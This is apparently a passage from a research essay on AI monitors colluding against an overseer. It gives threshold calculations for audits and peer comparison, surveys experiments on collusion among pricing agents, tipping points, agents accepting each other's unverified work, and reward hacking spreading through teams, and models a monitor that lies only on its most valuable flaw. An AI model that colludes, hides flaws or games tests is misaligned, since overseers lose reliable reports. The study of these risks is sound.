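Copies of one model may not need to inspect each other. If two copies face the same situation and reason the same way, each can expect the other to make the same choice. Glass treats a strategy's game against itself as the simplest case. The usual test of an equilibrium is whether a participant could gain by changing its strategy alone, but such copies can only change together.

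In the worked example, copies would compare all being honest with all being silent. As before, *h* is the share of partners that are honest components. Each copy earns 0.77 if all the copies are honest, whatever *h* is, and 0.66*h* + 1.00(1 − *h*), or 1 − 0.34*h*, if they are all silent. The two are equal when *h* is 0.23/0.34, so the threshold share is about 68%, compared with 78% for monitors that choose separately. With a mix of spot checks and peer comparison, the threshold is 61% for copies and 72% for monitors that choose separately. With a flat reward for unchecked tasks, it is 25% for both.

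Copies are easier to move out of silence than separate monitors, but harder to keep honest. A separate monitor in an honest group has no reason to fall silent, but copies would fall silent together and earn 1 each. Below the 68% threshold, copies therefore have no stable honest arrangement under plain peer comparison.

Under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, copies score higher for honesty than for silence, even without any components. But they score higher still by reporting "flawed" for odd reference numbers, until honest components make up 56% of partners. Copies may also settle on the same irrelevant feature more easily than unrelated models would. They also tend to share errors, which the example does not account for.

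Ordinary training would not necessarily teach copies to choose as a group. If a training method rewards each copy only for its own reports, it compares the rewards for honesty and silence given how the copy's partners currently behave. The threshold for abandoning silence therefore remains 78%, even though each update changes every copy. The lower figure applies to monitors that reason about the group's choice, or to training that rewards the group as a whole.

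### Monitors that want flaws to pass

So far, a silent monitor's only incentives have been to save effort and match its partners. Suppose instead that it gains *G* from every flaw that passes, in the same units as its reward, and that an audit always stops the flaw. The overseer audits a share *p* of tasks. The monitor gets a fixed reward for each unaudited task and *S* for a correct report on an audited one, where *S* was 1 in the earlier calculation.

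An honest monitor misses flaws on 3% of tasks and a silent one misses them on 30%. Silence therefore lets through an extra 0.27 flaws per task, except where an audit stops them, which is worth 0.27*G*(1 − *p*) to the monitor. It also saves 0.05 in effort. Honesty gains 0.20*S* for each audited task. The two strategies pay the same when

0.20*Sp* = 0.05 + 0.27*G*(1 − *p*),

which gives a threshold share of

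*p* = (0.05 + 0.27*G*) / (0.20*S* + 0.27*G*).

| Value of a passed flaw | *S* = 1 | *S* = 10 | *S* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* = 0 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| *G* = 1 | 68% | 14% | 1.6% |
| *G* = 10 | 95% | 59% | 12% |
| *G* = 100 | 99% | 93% | 58% |

When *G* is large, the threshold depends almost entirely on how *G* compares with *S*. If a monitor values a passed flaw at 10, the overseer would have to audit 95% of tasks at the original reward, redoing nearly all of the monitor's work. With 100 at stake in each audit, auditing 12% of tasks is enough.

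Audits that take place after the flawed code is in use can lead to a penalty for a false report, but they come too late to stop the flaw. In that case, with *G* at 10, even auditing every task would not make honesty the better choice unless *S* were at least 13.75. With *S* at 100, auditing about 14% of tasks would be enough.

These figures also hold only if every flaw has the same value to the monitor. A monitor that is certain it has found a flaw gains *S* by reporting it if an audit follows, and gains *G* by hiding it if no audit follows. It therefore has reason to report the flaw only when the chance of an audit is at least *G*/(*S* + *G*). If *S* is 100, that threshold is 9% when *G* is 10 and 91% when *G* is 1,000. A monitor could therefore report honestly on thousands of ordinary tasks and still lie about the task that matters most to it.

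### What an AI system has to lose

During training, reward can serve as *S* whether or not the monitor wants reward. The overseer can give audited tasks more weight, but multiplying every reward by 100 may have no effect because some common training methods rescale rewards. A monitor with its own goals might also report honestly during training so that training doesn't change those goals. After training, a score affects the monitor only if the overseer attaches a consequence to it.

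The overseer could respond to a false report by withdrawing or retraining the monitor. A reader of Drexler's post compared withdrawal to death for the AI system, since people would stop using a model they had caught deceiving them. But honest monitors are wrong on one task in ten. If the overseer audited 12% of tasks and withdrew a monitor after its first mistake, an honest monitor would last about 80 tasks on average. The overseer would have to wait for a pattern of errors or evidence of deliberate lying before withdrawing one.

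A monitor also loses little from withdrawal if it would never have used its later chances to let flaws through. If it does plan to use one, the threat of withdrawal gives it a reason to stay honest until the most valuable flaw appears, when it has the least left to lose. A monitor that expects its replacement to share its goals has less to lose at any point.

The overseer could instead promise an honest monitor something it values. This requires knowing what the monitor wants and convincing it that the overseer will keep the promise. Yudkowsky made the related point to Drexler that people who understood AI systems well enough to join their agreements could negotiate with a single system and would not need several to watch each other.

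Another option is to reduce *G*. A monitor that handles each task separately and cares only about its answer would gain nothing when a flaw gets through, and its threshold share would return to 25% at the original reward. Drexler's fixed systems with no memory of earlier tasks are an attempt to get close to such a monitor. Yudkowsky doubts that an overseer could confirm from behaviour alone that it had built one, because a system that understands its situation can choose which behaviour to show.

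## Whether one outsider breaks collusion among pricing agents

Much of the experimental evidence on collusion among AI agents comes from programs that set prices. A seller earns more when its rivals' prices are high, but it can also take their customers by charging slightly less. Economists can measure collusion by calculating where the agents' prices fall between the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Collusion among monitors is harder to measure because an overseer would need the true answers to detect it.

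The best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues (2020), used Q-learners, programs that learn by trial and error what each price earns, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. Nisan and Zerah (2026) recount in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that two of these Q-learners, without communicating, typically captured about 70% of the extra profit available from collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models also reach high prices when given innocuous instructions, partly because they try to avoid price wars.

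*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two firms, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A single outsider may therefore prevent collusion from forming, though the study does not show that one could break up existing collusion.

### How a no-regret seller undermines a cartel

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied what happens when one seller in a colluding group replaces its AI agent with a person. They assumed that the person sets prices using a no-regret strategy. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret as the gap between what a seller earned per round and what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. If a seller earned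 0.20 per round and could have earned 0.50 by always charging 0.60, its regret is at least 0.30. Under a no-regret strategy, this gap shrinks towards zero over many rounds, whatever the rivals do.

In the model, *N* sellers with no costs each choose a price between 0 and 1 in every round. The seller with the lowest price makes all the sales and earns that price, and tied sellers share it. The AI agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so they can use threats to keep prices high. For example, they might all charge 1 until someone charges less, then charge 0 forever. With five sellers charging 1, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that undercuts earns nearly 1 once and then nothing, so one that plans ahead has no reason to do it. Regret is calculated without accounting for how rivals would have responded, so a no-regret seller undercuts anyway and the price collapses.

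The agents could use milder threats, so that the price falls less when someone undercuts. Collina and colleagues proved a limit on how high the price can stay. The sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the one that earns least gets at most 1/*N*. Because the original strategies are an equilibrium, that seller can't earn more by switching to a no-regret strategy. If it does switch, it has no regret, so no fixed price would have earned it more than 1/*N* either.

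Always charging a price *p* earns *p* in each round in which every rival charges more. Rivals can therefore all charge more than *p* in at most a fraction 1/(*Np*) of rounds. With 20 sellers, they can all charge more than 0.50 in at most 10% of rounds. Adding up these limits over all prices caps the average market price, meaning the lowest price on offer, at

(1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

The cap is about 0.52 with five sellers and 0.20 with 20. It applies exactly when the lowest-earning seller switches, or when all sellers earn the same. Collina and colleagues' theorem covers any seller that earns no more than the median, but only up to a constant factor. Such a seller might earn as much as 2/*N*, and the same reasoning then gives caps of about 0.77 with five sellers and 0.33 with 20.

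If the highest-earning seller switches to a no-regret strategy, there may be no useful cap. Suppose one seller charges just under 1 and makes every sale, while the others charge 1 and threaten only each other. The favoured seller would keep charging just under 1 after switching, so the switch would not lower its price.

The caps also describe long-run averages. For a standard no-regret method with 100 possible prices, Hartline's guarantee still allows regret of 0.14 per round after 1,000 rounds, which raises the cap for 20 sellers from 0.20 to about 0.50. After 100,000 rounds, the cap is about 0.24.

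### When the other agents adapt

The results so far assume that the AI agents keep the strategies they had before the switch. Collina and colleagues also considered agents that know who has switched and settle on a new equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, the agents all charge 1, punish each other for charging less, and ignore the outsider. The outsider then charges just under 1 and makes every sale, so the market price stays near its maximum however many sellers there are. The AI agents earn nothing in this equilibrium, but with four or more sellers, another equilibrium keeps prices high and gives them a lasting share of the profit. Sceptics expect capable monitors to collude around an outsider in a similar way.

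Several outsiders are harder to ignore because they undercut each other. If *M* sellers follow no-regret strategies, at least one of them earns no more than 1/*M* of the market price. The earlier reasoning then caps the price at *M*/*e*^(*M*−1). This is 1 for one outsider, which is no limit, but 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four. The cap holds whatever the other agents do, so they cannot raise it by adapting. It also does not depend on their number, so four outsiders guarantee the same cap among five sellers as among 5,000.

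No-regret learners can keep prices fairly high, which is why the cap for two is as weak as 0.74. Nisan and Zerah proved that some pairs of no-regret learners can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers must buy from one of two sellers. They also identified a large class of learners that always end up near the competitive price when they face each other. These learners stop choosing any action that has almost always done worse than some alternative. Q-learners are outside this class because they will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

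### Language models facing other kinds of seller

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested outsiders in experiments with two sellers. Their main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. It saw up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices, but not the demand formula. The researchers instructed patient agents to value profit in the next round at 95% of profit now, and short-sighted agents to value only the current round. They ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

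| Pairing | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% | 195 |
| Patient and short-sighted language models | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient models, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% | 151 |
| Patient language model and adaptive Q-learner | 8% | never |
| Patient language model and frozen Q-learner | 2% | never |
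| Patient language models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% | 458 |

Two patient models set prices nearly three-quarters of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of about 1.92. When the rival was a frozen Q-learner, the price was only 8% of the way, and when the rival was a Q-learner that kept learning during the experiment, it was 25%. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the outsider's effect, because Keppo and colleagues recorded the lower of the two last-round prices when prices never settled, but the average price for the other pairings.

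Keppo and colleagues did not design the Q-learners to be competitive. They had first trained them against other Q-learners, the kind of pairing in which Calvano and colleagues found collusion. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learner's price kept fluctuating, and the language model eventually cut its own. Collusion failed because the two agents could not coordinate, even though each could probably have colluded with an agent of its own type.

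A difference in model size did not break the collusion. The larger model held a steady high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. The pair therefore took longer to settle than two models of equal size, but their prices ended up almost as far above the competitive level. Adding a smaller model from the same family to a group of monitors might likewise add little independence.

Adding more copies of the same model also helped less than the published figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five sellers, but they used the two-seller competitive price throughout, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers under the same demand. The four-seller price of 1.63 is about 23% above that, much the same markup as with two sellers.

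Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests, with five runs each, on GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. Two patient copies set prices 57% above the competitive level, while a patient copy paired with a short-sighted one set them 36% above it. The short-sighted partner removed just over a third of the price increase, compared with more than half in the DeepSeek tests. They did not pair GPT-5-mini with a Q-learner, so the strongest result for an outsider comes from one small model.

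### Which outsiders lower prices

Lee's own experiments mixed inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers and measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Results varied widely between mixtures. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than either model scored when all four sellers were copies of it, while one seller of each model averaged 0.02. Neither figure differs reliably from the single-model results after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

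After about 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude rarely responded when a rival undercut them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested such responses by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next moves in the two versions. Q-learners responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the forced one, but only one of nine language-model agents that relied on prompts alone punished the cut. Many language models therefore seem to charge high prices out of habit. An outsider can take sales from such agents but may not change their behavior.

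Training with an outsider can even lead agents to collude. When Tran and Yu trained a small language model against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed price near the competitive level, but when they trained it against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. Copies of the resulting agent could earn cartel-level profits together, and in four of nine training runs they also punished cheating well enough to protect those profits.

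Agents can also lead a predictable outsider to higher prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. In the run they describe, the language model matched the rule's price each round, so both sellers kept making sales, the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum by round 21. The language model was less successful against a faster learner, which used its rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The learner priced slightly below the language model and took 71% of the profit, and the language model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. A frozen monitor that never sees the other monitors' reports could not be led the way the simple rule was.

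An authority can also intervene from outside the market. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026) compares three kinds of oversight of two pricing agents: recording their prices, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing it. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and revision requests pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three. The kind of oversight that works best for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

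### Why an honest monitor differs from a price-cutter

Replacing one of two colluding language models with a Q-learner resembles replacing one of two colluding checkers, but the rewards are different. Suppose five sellers all charge 1 and earn 0.20 each. A seller that cuts its price to 0.99 earns 0.99 in that round, almost five times as much. In the worked example with monitors, when one monitor becomes honest while its partners stay silent, its reward falls from 1.00 to 0.61.

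A no-regret monitor in a silent group would therefore learn to be silent. The outsider in Collina and colleagues' model lowers prices because undercutting increases its rewards. An honest component stays honest even when that reduces its rewards, so their theorem doesn't cover its effect on the others. For the theorem's reasoning to apply to monitors, the payment rule must reward honesty even when the other monitors are silent, as spot-check payments do when checks are frequent enough. But every monitor that learns from its rewards would then have the same reason to be honest, with or without an outsider.

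High prices and silence also persist for different reasons. In Collina and colleagues' model, each seller would gain by undercutting in any single round, so the agents need threats to keep prices high. An outsider that undercuts can therefore set off a price war. Silence under peer comparison persists without threats, so an honest newcomer doesn't trigger retaliation. It only lowers the reward for silence, which remains higher than the reward for reporting while the share of honest monitors is below the 78% threshold.

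One cheap seller in the model can serve every customer, so its price becomes the market price even if no rival follows. But an honest monitor can protect the overseer only on the tasks it examines. If 20 monitors divide the tasks equally and one is honest, 95% of tasks still get an uninformative report. If all 20 report on every task, the overseer benefits only if it acts on a lone "flawed" verdict, which risks false alarms.

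## Whether a committed minority or a new partner changes how AI agents behave

An overseer who adds a few honest components wants the other monitors to start reporting honestly too. Researchers have tested whether AI agents adopt a minority's behaviour and whether they drop it when they get a new partner, but the settings differed from the worked example in ways that affect the answer.

### How a small group can overturn a convention

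The simplest of these settings is the naming game. In each round, the experimenter pairs the members of a group at random, and each member of a pair chooses a name for the same object without seeing the other's choice. As in peer comparison, both gain if the names match and lose if they don't, but here they have nothing to examine before choosing. Groups usually settle on one name, which is then an equilibrium because anyone who switches alone stops matching.

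Researchers then introduce committed participants who always use a different name. If both names earn the same reward, a player who knew how many partners used each name would switch only when more than half used the new one. But players see only their own recent rounds. Suppose 25% of the group is committed and everyone else chooses based on their last 12 partners. About 1.4% of the time, a player will by chance have met the new name in at least seven of those 12 rounds, and will switch. Other players then meet the new name slightly more often, so more of them switch, which makes the new name more common still. If only 15% of the group is committed, this happens 0.07% of the time, and the few players who switch soon switch back.

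Early estimates of the tipping point varied. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated about 10% for a model in which a speaker and a listener drop any alternatives to a name they both know. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested 194 people in ten online groups, paying them to give a pictured face the same name as their partner did. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began to push another. By the end, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, compared with at least 72% in the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%. Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal value, since the tipping point depends on how far back people look and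 how attached they are to the old name.

Silence is harder to overturn than a naming convention because monitors get more reward from silence than from honesty. In the worked example, a monitor gains from honesty only if more than 78% of its partners are honest, so a monitor that goes by its last 12 partners must have met at least ten honest ones. Estimating the tipping point from chance runs of partners gives about 24% for two equally rewarding names, which matches the figure that Centola and colleagues calculated for large groups, and about 60% for the worked example.

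Short memories therefore lower the share an overseer needs, but it stays well above 25%. Even the 60% figure assumes that monitors can see which partners were honest. An honest monitor reports "fine" on 66% of tasks, so most of its reports look the same as a silent monitor's. The shares in reputation theory are much smaller because its players reason about who might be committed, whereas players in the naming game only count what they have encountered.

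### Tipping points among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play the naming game with one another. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch cost 50. The prompt showed each copy the results of its last few interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. To test tipping, the researchers gave every copy a memory in which all players had used the same letter, either Q or M, and then introduced agents that always chose the other letter. These are the smallest numbers of committed agents that overturned each convention:

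| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents, while two-thirds of a Llama 2 group had to be committed before the rest gave up M. Yet a single copy with no memory chose Q and M about equally often. A preference for M appeared only after a few interactions, when copies responded differently to the same sequence of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded. An overseer could therefore test a monitor alone, find no preference for reporting "fine", and still end up with a group that is very hard to get to stop reporting it.

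The counts come from ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama 3, which also had a shorter memory than the other models. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the group's preference vary between models, which would be odd if they were all recalling the same literature.

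Monitors in a group may also differ widely in how many others they meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks with such differences. Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used tables recording how likely each of four models was to choose each word after any sequence of five interactions. They tested 11 pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short", and looked for the share of committed agents that overturned a convention in at least half of 200 runs.

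On the most uneven network, the median share was 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they were the least connected. The best-connected 2.5% of agents take part in so many interactions that they fill about 16% of all the places in them, roughly the same as a random 16% of agents or the least-connected 35%. The committed agents' share of interactions therefore seems to matter much more than their share of the population. An overseer with only a few honest components would get the most from them by comparing each one with as many monitors as possible.

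The committed share needed to overturn a convention varied widely around the median, however. With random placement in a group where everyone could meet everyone, GPT-4o agents gave up their preferred word at a median committed share of 17%, and QwQ-32B agents at 44%. Llama 3.1 agents gave up the word they did not prefer at only 0.2%. Sparse networks lowered the share for GPT-4o but raised it for Llama 3.1's preferred words, from 24% to 31%. In seven cases, all with the committed agents in the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when the whole population was committed.

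Because the range is so wide, an overseer would have to measure the tipping point for the particular monitors in use. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues did something similar for people in 2021, using measurable features of the population to predict where groups would tip.

### Agents that approve each other's unverified work

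Names are arbitrary, so a group is no worse off with a new one once everyone has switched. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied an arrangement closer to monitors staying silent, in which two AI agents accept each other's work without the evidence they are supposed to require.

In each episode, both agents check a short program against its specification and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange two rounds of messages, each limited to 200 characters, and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. The instructions allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, which lists every action the partner took while checking. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, too long to send, so an agent that follows this rule must always reject. But an agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and 10 more if its partner's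 verdict on its own work is right. Accepting usually earns more points, so after a few episodes many pairs start to accept based on a summary.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted, and saved a pair's full history the second time this happened. There were 45 such histories, 15 each from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each history could then continue in several ways, so Cahyono could compare a pair with itself under different conditions, over 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of later episodes that were collusive, usually over five episodes:

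| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and a notice says so | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
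| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to keep it going. Also removing the instruction to maximise reward from the prompt made no difference to GPT-6-Luna, which still colluded in 59% of episodes. Collusion persisted whether or not it had begun with an open agreement. Some Gemini and DeepSeek pairs had explicitly agreed to accept each other's summaries, and they kept doing so in every episode after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped.

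The audit message, which named the rule the agent had broken, reduced collusion in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories but in only six of the DeepSeek histories and three of the Gemini ones. When both agents' work is correct, mutual acceptance earns each of them 20 points, or 10 after the audit penalty, while mutual rejection earns them nothing. For an agent that was sure of its partner's work, the penalty reduced the gain from its own acceptance to zero, the same as for rejection. The pair was still better off colluding, so a larger penalty might have had more effect.

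Stopping the reward is a similarly limited test of habit. With no points at stake, the agents lost nothing by continuing to accept, and only the written rule gave them a reason to reject. Cahyono's results show that agents can continue a behaviour after its incentive is gone, but not that they would resist a reward that clearly favoured honesty, as the reward would above the threshold share.

### What the agents' memory preserved

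Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, but removing one part of the memory often did not. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the record of past messages, but still colluded in 26% of episodes when it lost the reasons given for past verdicts. Gemini's collusion rate fell to 45% without the messages, and DeepSeek's stayed near 100% whichever part Cahyono removed. Removing the private notes that the agents had written to themselves made little difference to any model.

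Simple repetition of past verdicts does not explain the persistence. Cahyono took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Of the next 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances.

A small test on five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that agents kept colluding because they remembered being rewarded for it. After the reward stopped without notice, agents with their full history colluded 72% of the time over the next ten episodes. Agents that remembered only the five most recent episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the second five, when they no longer remembered any rewarded episodes. Agents that remembered only two episodes stopped immediately. Remembering episodes in which the pair had colluded without a reward did not sustain the collusion.

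If monitors behave like this, an overseer who raises the share of honest components above the threshold may see no immediate change, because the monitors are still doing what used to be rewarded. Clearing their memories would speed up the change. But the agents in this experiment had fixed weights and learned only from the text they were given. If a monitor learned during training to stay silent, clearing its memory would not remove that behavior, which is stored in its weights.

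Removing the original obstacle, a limit on message length, worked better than penalties did. Cahyono lifted the limit so that the agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Colluding agents with their memories intact accepted faulty work in two of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories accepted none. This also shows that these agents were far from silent in the worked example's sense, because they still examined work and could tell good from bad when they had the evidence. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, none of the colluding agents lied to an auditor who asked whether the full log had arrived, although a truthful answer made their partner lose 10 points.

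Collusion may also be less persistent in other settings. Cahyono repeated most of the experiment with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, using five histories. After a notice that the reward had stopped, one episode in 25 was collusive, and after the audit message, one in 20 was. All the main results come from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped more easily.

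### Why a replacement is not a frozen checker

When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent after the reward had stopped, the new agent rejected every time, so by definition no episode was collusive. The remaining agent changed much less. With GPT-6-Luna, it accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts, down from 88% with its old partner. With Gemini, the rate fell from 100% to 56%. With DeepSeek, it was 99%, and the new partner had no visible effect. Within five episodes, then, a partner that always followed the rule had moved two of the three models part of the way back towards following it. When Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new, the rate stayed at 73%.

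While the reward remained in place, newcomers rejected at first but soon learned to accept. Pairs with one experienced colluder returned to collusion within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with two of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it was 13 of 15 runs compared with four. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run, whether or not one agent was experienced. Collusion also returned when the newcomer was a different model, in 69 of 90 runs across the six combinations of different models, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

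An overseer who replaces a silent monitor with a fresh copy, or even with another company's model, should therefore expect the newcomer to learn to stay silent if silence is still rewarded, which a non-strategic component would not do. The newcomers in this experiment could learn from the reward, unlike the frozen pricing program that kept a language model's prices down, so we can infer little about frozen checkers from their failure. The closest thing to a frozen checker was the newcomer that received no reward, and it rejected throughout.

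A frozen checker might not have helped much in this game anyway. The reward in Cahyono's experiment depends on whether a verdict is correct, not on whether the two agents agree. An agent whose partner always rejects still earns 10 points for accepting sound work, as it would with any other partner. The partner's honesty therefore influences the agent only by example, whereas under peer comparison it also makes silence less rewarding. Cahyono's experiment tests whether a good example is enough alone, and it mostly was not.

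### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad examples have a much stronger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

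Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6-Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After seeing a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6-Terra cheated 58% of the time instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

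Agents' copying depended partly on whether a cheat was labeled as accepted, but seeing a cheat did harm even without approval. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheat's author had been penalized cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance seems to act as permission, and that the cheat also shows agents a method that works when every honest solution fails.

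These agents had fixed weights and no points to earn, so they were not responding to rewards the way the worked example assumes. Cheating still carried over to new work within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. As in Cahyono's experiment, much of the behaviour disappeared without the memory of how it began.

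In the experiment most relevant to a committed minority, Vaid used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Each network included one agent that always cheated and 64, a quarter of the total, that always submitted honest code. No submission carried a label. On the first problem, the share of ordinary agents that cheated still rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

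One cheat therefore spread even though the group's share of committed honest agents matched the share that had overturned conventions in human groups. Vaid did not run the networks without the honest agents for comparison, so they may still have slowed the spread. But their code visibly failed the test, which seriously weakened their example. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who had seen no one's work.

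Honest agents had more influence when they explained themselves. When the 64 planted agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. Even with a warning, 82% of agents cheated once the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

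It is less clear how strongly behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in one real incident, the agents that found others' suggestions for cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

An overseer could prevent this kind of copying by hiding monitors' reports from one another. Under peer comparison, honest partners would still affect a monitor's rewards, but the monitor would no longer see honest reports or warnings. Because cheating spread much faster than honesty in these experiments, hiding the reports may do more good than harm.

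## How much trusted data keeps models from training each other into empty agreement

The agents in the cheating experiments had fixed weights and copied what they saw. Training can also lead to empty agreement, even when a model never sees anyone else's report. Researchers who train language models on mathematics have tried to fix this problem by supplying correct answers to some questions. Their results give some idea of how much trusted data is enough when rewards change the model's weights.

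### How majority-vote rewards go wrong

A common way to train a model to reason is to reward answers that match a known correct answer. When the correct answer isn't known, researchers can use a majority vote instead, which is peer comparison among copies of one model. The model attempts each question several times, often eight, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

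Rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote often helps at first, because its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second reason: many rewards are correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and eight attempts give 12 twice, 15 once and five other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, so the two 12s are wrongly rewarded and the 15 wrongly gets nothing, but the other five rightly get nothing. After more training, six attempts might say 12, one 15 and one something else, so only one reward in eight is right. Once all eight say 12, they all earn the same reward, so no attempt is above average and training can no longer correct the error.

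Pan and colleagues measured this decline in a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on competition mathematics. The proportion of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the vote picked the right answer about 70% of the time throughout. The model's average score across four tests still rose from 27% to 33%.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. The models' accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The votes had started getting less accurate before the fall. When the researchers used the true answers to remove the wrong votes, training stayed stable, so the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

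A collapsed model resembles a group of silent monitors in that any answer all the copies give earns the full reward, right or wrong, and a copy that changes its answer alone earns nothing. Unlike monitors that choose silence, the copies can reach agreement without aiming for it or predicting it, because training strengthens whichever answer was most common. Their answers can still vary with the question, so a collapsed model is not always uninformative in the strict sense.

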